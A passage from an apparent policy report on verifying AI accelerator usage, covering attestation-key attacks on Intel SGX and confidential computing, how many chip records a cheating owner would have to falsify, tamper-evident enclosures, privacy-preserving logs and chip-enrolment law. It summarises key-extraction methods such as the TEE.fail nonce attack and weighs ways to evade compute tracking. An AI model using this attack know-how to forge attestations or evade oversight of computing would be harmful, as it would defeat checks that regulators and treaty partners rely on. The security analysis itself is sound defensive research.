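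Tracking designs can also reintroduce shared secrets. In one protocol from Petrie and Aarne, each accelerator encrypts its outgoing data with a single key shared with every chip that receives the data. Anyone who compromised one receiver could read the sender's messages or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, so that forgeries can be detected.

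### Attacks that need only software

Foreshadow, disclosed in 2018, read enclave data from the processor's cache, which gave attackers the attestation key. Plundervolt used a power-saving feature to lower the processor's voltage until it miscalculated, then worked out encryption keys from the faulty results. CacheOut pushed data out of the cache into internal buffers that leaked, and SGAxe used this to extract attestation keys. Later, ÆPIC Leak recovered leftover enclave data through an outdated part of the processor.

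The owner of a machine can carry out all these attacks without opening it. The 2025 attacks need a probe on the wires to the memory but are still cheap:

| Attack | Access | Cost | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Control of the machine's software | No special equipment | Enclave data and attestation keys | Microcode update, with hyper-threading (running two tasks on one core) turned off |
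| Plundervolt (2019) | Control of the voltage settings | No special equipment | Encryption keys | Microcode update that blocks those settings |
| CacheOut and SGAxe (2020) | Control of the machine's software | No special equipment | Enclave data and attestation keys | Microcode update |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Control of the machine's software | No special equipment | Enclave data and attestation keys | Microcode update, with hyper-threading turned off |
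| WireTap (2025) | The opened server, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | An attestation key | None from Intel |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The opened server, with DDR4 memory | A small budget | Data from encrypted memory | None from Intel |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The opened server, with DDR5 memory, and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning keys, and signing keys from AMD-protected virtual machines | Microcode can't fix it on current Intel processors |

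Another attack, PLATYPUS, shows a risk in logging power. It used Intel's built-in power monitor to work out keys from small changes in consumption, and Intel had to restrict access to the monitor. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend preventing software from seeing any effect an enclave has on power, temperature or performance counters, but a tracking system needs those same readings from accelerators. Reporting totals once a minute should leak far less than rapid readings, though designers would still have to check whether the log's signing key could be worked out from the log.

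### How long repairs took

When researchers find a flaw in SGX, Intel writes a microcode update. Computer and motherboard makers then have to include it in new firmware, because SGX can't rely on the operating system to install it. Van Schaik and colleagues collected firmware updates from six manufacturers and counted about 5,300 fixes, each the first for a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release a fix for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. By comparison, an earlier study of ordinary software found that developers had fixed 78.8% of security flaws by the day they became public.

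These figures show when a fix became available, so owners must have installed it later, if at all. If every chip in the example fleet stayed vulnerable for 52 days, the total would be 5.2 million chip-days, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Accelerators should be patched sooner, because they have one firmware supplier and professional staff.

Intel also has to decide when to stop trusting machines that lack the fix. ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022, but Intel planned to keep giving vulnerable machines a clean result until as late as March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their attacks, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November for some machines and to January for others. Until those dates, a verifier couldn't tell a vulnerable machine from a safe one.

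### Reading a key from the memory wires

Separate teams in the United States and Europe published the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

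The WireTap team then extended its attack to newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building a probe from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

Servers encrypt the data they send to memory, so the probe captures only scrambled values. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can tell when a value recurs there without knowing what it is.

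This was enough to reveal a key during signing. Intel's signatures use a fresh secret number, k, each time. If h is the hash of the message, d the signing key, and r and s the two halves of the signature, then:

s = (h + r·d) / k

All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. The message and signature aren't secret, so anyone who learns k can calculate the key:

d = (s·k − h) / r

To sign, the processor takes k a few bits at a time and uses them to look up an entry in a small table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, then matched later memory traffic to those recordings. Each match revealed a few bits of k. They recovered the key from a single signature, on a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date.

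The weakness came from a compromise that let SGX protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but they could protect only 512 megabytes, while server processors protect up to a terabyte. Accelerator designers face similar pressure. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power.

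An accelerator is harder to probe this way because its main memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert a circuit board. The server's own processor, which usually handles data from the accelerators, is easier to reach.

### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

In Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, a verifier needs both the GPU's quote and an attestation from the protected virtual machine on the server's processor that this GPU is the one doing the customer's work.

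Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. They forged the processor's quote, then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The customer's checks passed, but the work ran without any of the promised protection. The researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU, though some press accounts could give that impression.

Registering every GPU under its own key limits this kind of borrowing, as it does with other relays. But the attack seriously weakens any scheme in which the server's processor attests to unsigned power readings or kernel logs. Suppose an owner has 32,000 accelerators in 4,000 servers. If the verifier accepted any genuine Intel processor, the owner could use one extracted key to sign false readings for all of them. If the verifier checked each processor against a list, the owner would have to extract a key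 for every server.

### "Out of scope"

Intel confirmed in a 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but it maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Nvidia's confidential computing is also not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to Monfared and colleagues.

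The companies' position makes sense for ordinary cloud customers, who can rely on the data centre's guards to stop anyone from soldering probes to the memory. In tracking, the guards work for the operator under suspicion, so a verifier can't rely on them to prevent this.

There was still no fix in 2026. Chuang and colleagues expect memory probes to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them that microcode can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Some blockchain services have instead started checking that a processor is in a trustworthy data centre, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure, which is close to keeping a small registry. For accelerators, someone other than the owner would have to confirm that the place was secure.

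### How many chips a cheat would have to falsify

Each chip in the example fleet does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. To hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, the owner would have to falsify the records of about 32,000 chips. Even if the chips ran at peak speed, which real training doesn't reach, the owner would have to falsify the records of about 13,000.

If extracting a key took 45 minutes, as with WireTap, 32,000 keys would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 person-years. At three hours each, they would take 48 person-years. Even then, wages at $200,000 per person-year would total less than $10 million, for a fleet of 100,000 chips that costs $3 billion at $30,000 each. Physical extraction scales badly mainly because the owner would have to take thousands of chips out of service, leave no visible damage and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. If a third of the fleet showed damage, an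 inspector who examined ten chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one damaged chip.

Other methods take little extra effort for each additional chip:

| Method | Effort to go from one chip to 32,000 | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting keys physically | Hours of work on each chip | Damage, downtime or a whistleblower |
| Exploiting a firmware flaw through software | Running the same program on every chip | Outside meters, or someone else finding the flaw |
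| Stealing the maker's certificate-signing key | Signing more certificates | Comparison with the maker's shipping list |
| Stealing the maker's firmware-signing key | Installing the same altered firmware on every chip | Measurements that don't match the reference values |
| Altering readings before the chip signs them | Copying the same software to every server | Outside meters |

A firmware flaw is particularly dangerous because it may leave no physical trace. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in 2025 that AMD processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash, so attackers could load malicious microcode. Someone who found a similar flaw in an accelerator could run altered firmware without stealing anything from the maker.

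A thief with the firmware-signing key could make altered firmware start normally, but if permanent code in the chip measured the firmware, its hash would not match the maker's reference values. To pass attestation, the thief would also have to forge those values. Makers should therefore sign firmware and reference values with different keys and store the keys separately.

### Recovering from a leak

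After a serious flaw is found, the maker has to release new firmware, get chips to prove that they run it, and stop accepting the old version. Rollback protection should then prevent owners from reinstalling the flawed firmware. Whether these steps restore trust depends on which secret leaked.

Under the DICE scheme, a chip combines its permanent secret with a hash of the first firmware it runs, and derives its keys from the result. If the flaw exposed only that derived value, replacing the firmware gives the chip new keys that the thief doesn't know. If the permanent secret leaked, an update doesn't help, because the thief can hash the new firmware and repeat the calculation to get the new keys. The registry would then have to retire the chip's identity or, if the hardware allows it, have an inspector supervise the installation of a new secret.

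A maker also can't safely issue a new certificate to whoever signs a request with the old key, because the thief could sign the same request. The chip has to prove its identity with a secret that didn't leak, or be checked in person by an inspector.

The old keys also need revoking. SGX originally used anonymous group signatures, which hid which processor had signed a quote. Revocation was slow because the signer had to prove that it wasn't any of the revoked machines. Van Schaik and colleagues calculate that an attacker could spend $36 million to publish the keys of 720,000 machines in one group, and that each attestation in that group would then take about an hour. At the same rate, revoking 32,000 keys would add nearly three minutes to every attestation. A registry with named keys avoids this delay by looking each key up in a list.

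Owners need a grace period to install updates, but a cheat can exploit it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators stop working unless they regularly receive a licence, and that each licence specify the oldest acceptable firmware. Three-month licences would let an owner ignore an urgent fix for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but create more work, and a fault in the licensing service could stop the whole fleet. A less drastic rule would let unpatched chips keep running but require the auditor to assume they ran at peak speed.

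The ledger will also contain entries that chips signed before anyone discovered the flaw. Their signatures remain mathematically valid, so the auditor has to judge them by other evidence:

| Entry | Treatment |
|---|---|
| In the ledger before the flawed firmware was released | Accept, if the permanent secret is safe |
| Signed under flawed firmware, and an outside meter agrees | Accept as an estimate, within the meter's margin of error |
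| Signed under flawed firmware, with no outside evidence | Assume the chip ran at peak speed |
| Signed under the fixed firmware with a new, certified key | Accept |

Suppose 40,000 chips had flawed firmware for 30 days and no outside meter covered them. At peak speed they could have done about 10²⁶ operations, so an auditor couldn't rule out a training run of that size from the ledger alone. The auditor also couldn't reliably tell when a cheat first learned of the flaw. Publishing the ledger's roots would still stop a thief from using a newly stolen key to rewrite older entries.

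### Seals, sensors and second processors

Since the owner has the chips, physical protection has to make tampering visible, or destroy something the owner needs. Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to do this for flexHEG, the sealed design with a second processor:

| Protection | What happens if someone breaks in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras, with inspections | Visible damage or a recording | Nothing happens until someone looks |
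| Enclosure whose physical properties generate the key | The damage destroys the key | Measuring the enclosure may take seconds, and an attacker might read the key while the chip uses it |
| Enclosure with active sensors | The device wipes its keys or disables the accelerator | Needs a battery, and false alarms are expensive |

Sensors can detect a broken wire mesh, sudden temperature changes, radiation or lasers. To disable the accelerator, the enclosure could release a stored electrical charge into it, permanently change tiny links in its circuits, or ignite a small amount of reactive material on its surface. If one enclosure in a thousand disabled its accelerator by mistake each year, the example fleet would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million.

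Similar enclosures already protect the small processors that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and know of no public break of any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per device.

Heat makes an accelerator harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. One suggestion is to force air through a metal-coated foam and use radio signals to check that nobody has disturbed it. Another is to seal a liquid loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

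Repairs are another problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, the example fleet would have about 4,900 interruptions in 90 days. Some of these would require opening an enclosure, and inspectors would then have to check the work and reseal the equipment. A larger enclosure could include spare chips to reduce visits, but breaking into it would expose more accelerators at once.

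The second processor monitors the data that enters and leaves the accelerator, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports of its work. The second processor's firmware could still have flaws, and a state that took part in the design might deliberately add one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting seals to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing the processor another 10 to 40.

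### Is visible tampering enough?

Ansari, who favours hardware that shows tampering over hardware that prevents it, divides likely attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly exploit software and firmware, which secure boot can help prevent. Well-funded groups might also induce voltage faults or read keys from a chip's power use. States could open chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Cheating only has to cost companies and well-funded groups more than complying would, but if states cheat, it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

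TEE.fail weakens part of this argument. A company with a $1,000 probe can now physically attack a server processor, so Ansari's first group may be more dangerous than he assumes. The wage estimate for 32,000 chips also suggests that cost wouldn't stop a rich owner if accelerator keys were equally easy to extract. His conclusion still looks right for physical attacks, because hiding the damage on thousands of inspected chips is much harder than paying for the work. The seals would have to cover the whole server, since someone can remove a memory probe after using it and leave the chip undamaged.

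Petrie and Aarne similarly conclude that making tampering visible is enough for checking past work. It doesn't guarantee future behaviour, because a state that has decided to break a treaty openly won't care about broken seals. Only an enclosure that disables the accelerator could stop that state from using its chips. Export controls present a related difficulty because an inspector may be unable to enter the building.

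Ansari's survey also shows how much of this protection is missing. He sorts the mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection gets the highest rating, and remote attestation with commercial hardware is one step lower. Attestation that could resist a state with physical access still needs research, as does flexHEG. He based the ratings on his own reading of published work, and neither manufacturers nor a panel of experts has confirmed them.

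He thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain tampering than through attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change at a factory could affect an entire production run. Seals would not help, since the chips would already be compromised when inspectors sealed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the second processor's published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three such processors, from different manufacturers, on each accelerator and following the majority when the processors disagree.

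## Limiting what the logs reveal

Protecting the signing keys better makes a log harder to forge, but its readers can still learn about the owner's business. A company that fears for its trade secrets will resist enrolling its chips, and a state may refuse altogether. Petrie and colleagues warn that verifying AI development by current methods would require so much openness that it could compromise national security. Such openness could even speed up a race by passing technology from one rival to another.

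### Who could learn what

| Reader | What the records could show | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator or the chipmaker | How many chips a company has, how busy they are, and when large jobs start and stop | Predicting a product launch, or setting prices |
| A rival developer who obtains the records | The approximate size and design of a model | Copying the design |
| A cloud provider's staff or other customers | Which model a customer runs, and how heavily | Learning a competitor's plans |
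| A foreign state | Where the chips are, and which sites do the most work | Choosing targets for spying or sabotage |

Even a bare total of operations can be used to estimate a model's size. Suppose a leaked ledger shows that 32,000 of the example chips worked together for 90 days and did 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb, from experiments that DeepMind published in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Training a model with N weights takes 6N operations per token, so the whole run takes 6N × 20N = 120N² operations, which implies about 900 billion weights. Many developers use far more data, and at 200 tokens per weight the same total implies only 290 billion.

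A rival would therefore learn the scale of the project but little about the design. A full kernel log would reveal much more, because the matrix dimensions in each entry depend directly on the width of the model's layers.

The map of sites is only partly secret, because satellites can photograph the large building and heavy power connection that a 70-megawatt data centre needs. The registry would also reveal the exact number of chips, and the ledger would reveal how heavily they are used.

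### What experiments have recovered

Monfared and colleagues argue that monitoring must not leak model architectures, training data or application logic. Experiments suggest that this is a demanding standard.

The newest attack works between customers who share a GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one chip into partitions, but Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that the partitions of a GH200 still share a driver. Their spy program, which needed only ordinary user rights, repeatedly timed the driver moving a piece of memory to the GPU. This takes longer when the driver is also serving a neighbouring customer. From 48 seconds of these timings, a classifier identified which of 20 language models the neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A classifier trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's scored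 72%.

For one small model answering one prompt at a time, the researchers also estimated the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 tokens on average. Nvidia told them it considers the leak too coarse to be a security issue. The attack is also limited to models that the spy has recorded beforehand, so it couldn't identify a secret new one.

Radio emissions from a GPU can reveal the design of a neural network that the attacker has never seen. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna to pick up signals from five models of consumer GPU at distances of up to 6 metres. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and settings such as layer size with 94.0%. A hall of thousands of chips would presumably produce far more interference than the single computers they targeted.

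Such attacks need equipment near the chip or a program running on it, but a tracking system would deliver similar data to its readers every day. The closest match to a power log is in *Energon* (2025), where Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues read the power and temperature of an A40 GPU seven times a second using nvidia-smi, which requires no special rights. From two-minute recordings, they told four families of public language models apart with 89% accuracy on average. Within the two families they examined further, they identified the number of layers or attention heads (units that relate words to one another) every time.

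Rahman and Tajdari describe the GPU readings their classifier uses as privacy-preserving. The readings exclude weights and training data, but the A40 results show that power and temperature can still reveal a model's design, though one reading per second probably reveals less than seven per second. Nvidia advised Chaudhuri and colleagues to disable telemetry for security-sensitive uses, but a tracking scheme needs it enabled.

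Hourly kernel summaries would also leak information about a model's architecture, even without the order in which the kernels ran. In *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023) used a profiler to total the time spent on each type of kernel, and compared the totals with those of 90 known architectures. On the same type of GPU, the best classifier was right every time, and some classifiers needed only three of the measurements. Pruning a model to half its capacity didn't protect it. When the reference recordings came from a different type of GPU, the best score fell to 75%. Cloud customers usually can't run a profiler on each other's work, but a regulator who received totals by kernel type would have much the same information.

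More detailed records make it possible to copy more of a model. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes how to work out a model's layers and their dimensions from memory accesses and kernel timings. *Hermes Attack* (2020) shows how to rebuild a model from the traffic between a computer's CPU and GPU.

Users' words can leak too. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering prompts and answers from the emissions of small devices. It also describes Whisper Leak, an earlier attack that infers a prompt's topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Many large models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. A ledger would not contain such detailed data unless someone logged the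 chips' traffic token by token.

The 200-byte entries in the example ledger give one energy figure a minute, while the A40 experiment used 420 readings. One-minute totals probably hide a model's layers, though none of these experiments tested them. The link traffic in each entry would still suggest which chips were working together, and so how large each job was.

### Hiding which chip signed

If a chip signs every entry with its permanent key, anyone with a copy of the ledger can follow that chip for years. The TPM's designers faced the same problem, because websites could have used a computer's endorsement key to track its owner.

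The TPM's designers first tried to protect owners' privacy with a privacy certificate authority, which certifies the TPM's attestation key without naming the TPM. Other services never see the endorsement key, and the TPM can use a different attestation key for each service. But the authority knows which TPM has which keys, so the owner loses this protection if the authority colludes with a service or someone hacks it. The authority also has to be available whenever a TPM needs a new key.

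In 2004 Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a method that avoids trusting the authority. The device chooses a secret number, and an issuer signs it without seeing it. The device can later give the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the device holds a signed secret and reveals nothing else. The verifier learns that some genuine device signed the message, but even the issuer can't tell which one.

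Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) brought a similar method to SGX, using one public key to check signatures from a whole group of processors. The resulting anonymity made stolen SGX keys slow to revoke.

Full anonymity would also make it impossible to count chips. If an auditor received 100,000 valid anonymous signatures in a minute, they could have come from 100,000 chips or from one chip that signed 100,000 times. An owner could ship 40,000 chips abroad and have the other 60,000 sign in their place.

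An option in direct anonymous attestation allows a compromise. With each signature, the chip sends a pseudonym:

P = bᶠ mod p

Here p is a large prime number, and b is a base that everyone calculates from the name of the audit period. The chip also proves that the f in its pseudonym is the secret the issuer signed. Its pseudonym therefore stays the same throughout one period and changes in the next. The registry would check each chip's permanent key at enrolment and issue only one signed secret per chip, so that no chip could appear as two.

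A toy example with p = 23 shows how this works. Suppose the base is 2 in the third quarter and 3 in the fourth:

| Chip | Secret | Third-quarter pseudonym | Fourth-quarter pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 3³ = 27, which leaves 4 |
| B | 5 | 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9 | 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13 |

When the prime is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret or to tell that 8 and 4 belong to the same chip. The auditor counts the chips by counting the pseudonyms. The owner who shipped 40,000 chips abroad could produce only 60,000 pseudonyms. If a thief copied a key into a second device and both devices reported, the auditor would find two entries for the same minute under one pseudonym.

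Other fields in the entry could undo this protection. The monotonic counter never resets, so a chip whose counter stands at 4,812 when one quarter ends is probably the chip at 4,813 when the next begins. The entry would have to give the count since the start of the quarter and leave out the registry number, and each quarter would need a new hash chain. Even then, the small, consistent error in each chip's power sensor might link its entries across quarters.

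Pseudonyms prevent the auditor from building long histories of individual chips and make faults harder to trace. If 99,990 pseudonyms appear for 100,000 registered chips, the auditor can't tell which ten chips are missing. The auditor could find out through a separate roll call in which chips respond with their permanent keys, without connecting the chips to their work.

Pseudonyms for chips hide fairly little when the fleet has one owner, because the most sensitive facts are the totals and their timing. Pseudonyms would be more useful in a shared cloud, where tracking a particular chip might mean tracking a particular customer.

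### Hiding the numbers

The readings themselves need separate protection, and each method takes something away from the auditor:

| Method | Cost | Maturity | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals | None, and it saves storage | Usable now | Short events and the rhythm of training |
| Site totals | Very low | Usable now | Sight of individual chips |
| Commitments opened on request | One hash per reading, plus storage for the hidden values | Standard cryptography, but chips need new firmware | Every entry outside the sample |
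| Zero-knowledge totals | More calculation, mostly for the owner | In use for cryptocurrencies, but no accelerator supports it | Anything the agreed question leaves out |
| Analysis in a jointly trusted machine | A secure room, and inspection of the machine by both sides | The parts exist, but no machine that rival states both accept | The freedom to explore the data |

Reporting power readings less often hides little about the work unless the reduction is very large. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their ten million readings a second by a factor of 256 and could still classify the work almost as well. Hourly totals would hide far more, but the auditor could no longer catch an owner who replayed an old power log. Site totals need long intervals too, because Kimpson and colleagues could detect training in the simulated power draw of a whole data centre. If the owner calculates the totals, the auditor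 has to trust that they are correct.

A commitment is a hash of a reading joined to a random number. The chip publishes this hash in place of the reading. The owner keeps the reading and the random number, and reveals them only if the auditor selects that entry. Without the random number, anyone could hash every possible reading and see which hash matched, because a 700-watt chip uses at most about 42,000 joules a minute.

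If 1% of the entries were false, opening 300 at random would give the auditor a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. This would expose only 0.0002% of the fleet's 144 million entries for the day. But the auditor would still need other evidence, such as a reading from an outside meter, to recognise the entry as false.

With a different kind of commitment, the auditor can check a total without opening any entries. For a reading x and a random number r, the chip publishes:

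C = gˣ × hʳ mod p

Here g and h are public numbers. Multiplying two commitments adds the readings inside them, because g⁴ × g⁷ = g¹¹. If three chips did 4, 7 and 5 units of work, anyone could multiply their commitments to get a commitment to 16. The owner could then give a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden total was below 20, and the auditor would learn nothing else about it. The cryptocurrency Monero has used short proofs of this kind since 2018 to keep payments secret.

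Deciding which log entries to add up is harder than the cryptography. The example fleet does 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a limit of 10²⁶ per model can't simply apply to the fleet's total. The owner has to assign entries to jobs, and could split one forbidden run into several declared jobs that each stay below the limit. Link traffic and timing might expose the split, but the proof hides them. The auditor could also erode the owner's secrecy by requesting many proofs, since ten proofs about different limits could narrow a total to about a thousandth of its possible range.

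The last option is for both sides to trust one machine, which receives the full records, runs an agreed program and releases only the verdict. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is a good candidate for the program. It learns the pattern of the chip's electric current during declared work, then flags anything different. In tests on an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, without using any software logs. The machine could report only the alarms and keep the recordings private.

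The experiment used one GPU and a small model, and the method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the example fleet would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Investigating each one would reveal some of the information the machine should protect.

Confidential computing could keep the records secret inside the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a reported slowdown of 4% to 8% for the H100's confidential mode, though it notes that tests have concentrated on models with up to 70 billion weights. A slowdown of that size would hardly matter for analysing logs. Physical access is a bigger problem, because attacks like TEE.fail mean that neither side should rely on a machine in the other's building. The two sides would need to keep the machine in a room that they guard together.

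Petrie and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find a third party that all major powers would trust, so they propose using flexHEG's second processors instead.

### One entry, from chip to regulator

Suppose chip 48,213 works at its usual rate for one minute on 12 August. It uses 42,000 joules and does 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. With quarterly pseudonyms and commitments, the parties would see:

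| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Owner | The chip's identity, both readings and the random numbers that hide them |
| Customer renting the chip | Nothing, unless the owner passes it on |
| Ledger operator | The pseudonym, time, commitments and signature |
| Witnesses | One hash that covers this entry and all the others |
| Auditor | The same as the operator, plus the readings if it selects this entry |
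| Regulator | The number of chips, and proof that a declared total is below the limit |
| Chipmaker | Nothing |

The chipmaker could still learn from the roll calls which chips the auditor is checking and when, if the auditor asks the maker's server whether each certificate is still valid. The auditor can avoid this by downloading the whole list of revoked certificates.

Idle chips also have to send entries of the same size and at the same intervals as busy ones. Otherwise the ledger operator could tell which chips were idle without opening any commitments.

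### The surveillance objection

Cryptography can't limit what a government later orders companies to hand over. O'Gara and colleagues, who see promise in hardware mechanisms, acknowledge that governments could use them to increase surveillance, infringe citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activities. A registry would tell officials who owns large amounts of computing. With detailed logs from a cloud provider, they could also see when a newspaper or a university was running a large job, and press the provider to stop it. A firmware update could add new fields to the log years after the owners had accepted it. Stallman similarly feared that companies would change the rules on people's computers.

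Rules limited to data-centre chips, a minute share of all chips, would leave most personal devices, such as phones and laptops, alone. Gaming hardware is a harder case. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. If a gaming card had a fifth of the example chip's speed, a training run at the European threshold would take about 16,000 cards over 90 days. A rule that covered every such card would reach millions of homes, but a regulator could look for bulk buyers without tracking households.

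A fixed limit on chip speed would eventually have the same effect. If gaming cards doubled in speed every three years, they would catch up with the example chip in about seven years, and the limit would then cover them.

The reply is less convincing for people whose data passes through a data centre. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may be using a phone that nobody tracks, but the question still goes to a data-centre chip, so their privacy depends on how little that chip's log contains. One-minute totals for a chip that serves many users would be very unlikely to reveal the question, but a record of which experts the model used might.

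O'Gara and colleagues call for guardrails on how third parties access the information and act on it. Attestation could help enforce one of them. If the maker publishes the logging firmware's code, outsiders can check which fields it records and calculate its measurement. Adding a field would change the measurement, so owners could detect the change on their own chips, though they would still need a court or a legislature to reverse it.

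## Who can be made to report, and which chips are covered

Even a log that reveals very little is a burden to a chip's owner, who has to install software, answer challenges and let inspectors in. As with the game companies' checks, owners with something to hide will comply only if refusing means losing something, such as a licence or access to new chips.

### Five ways to enrol a chip

| Route | What an owner loses by refusing | Closest example in late 2026 | Chips it misses |
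|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary service | The service itself | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, as first offered | Those of anyone with something to hide |
| Sales contract | Future deliveries and partner status | Fleet Intelligence, as now required of some buyers | Other makers' chips and second-hand ones |
| Export licence | Permission to receive or keep using the chips | The US rule on remote access | Chips that never leave the exporting country, and foreign designs |
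| Domestic law | Money, or the right to operate | Malaysia's planned disclosure rule | Chips in other countries |
| Treaty | The other side's compliance | None | Chips in states that stay out |

A sales contract is quick to change, but the seller has less leverage over the buyer once the buyer has all the chips it wants. Domestic law is the most direct way to cover chips that are already installed, whoever made them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the United States, Representative Bill Foster plans a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, which would be checked before a chip could connect.

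### How Nvidia's optional service became compulsory

In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that Fleet Intelligence was unlikely to stop smuggling because it was still optional, and operators could decline to join.

In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring new cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips, Tom's Hardware reported. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence of all neoclouds outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

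The requirement doesn't apply to American providers, or to foreign universities, governments and companies that run chips for themselves. Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties. The announcement also doesn't mention what work the chips do, though the agent's unsigned power and utilisation readings could already serve as a crude activity log.

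A single customer may have bought about as many GPUs as Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. That would buy about 115,000 GPUs, assuming $40,000 for each GPU and its share of a server. The US and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing.

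### The Chip Security Act

A law could reach more buyers than Nvidia's contracts do. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had cleared the Act, with minimal changes, for the final version of the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

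The details here come from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June. It allows four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site.
2. Periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. The company must keep continuous, secure control of them.
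3. Location checks that time a chip's answer to a trusted server.
4. Any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but no hardware has to sign them. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without using device keys. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

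The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Deadline | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms on exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Require the stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

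If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as the end of 2027. Stronger ones could take until the end of 2030, even if the first assessment recommended them.

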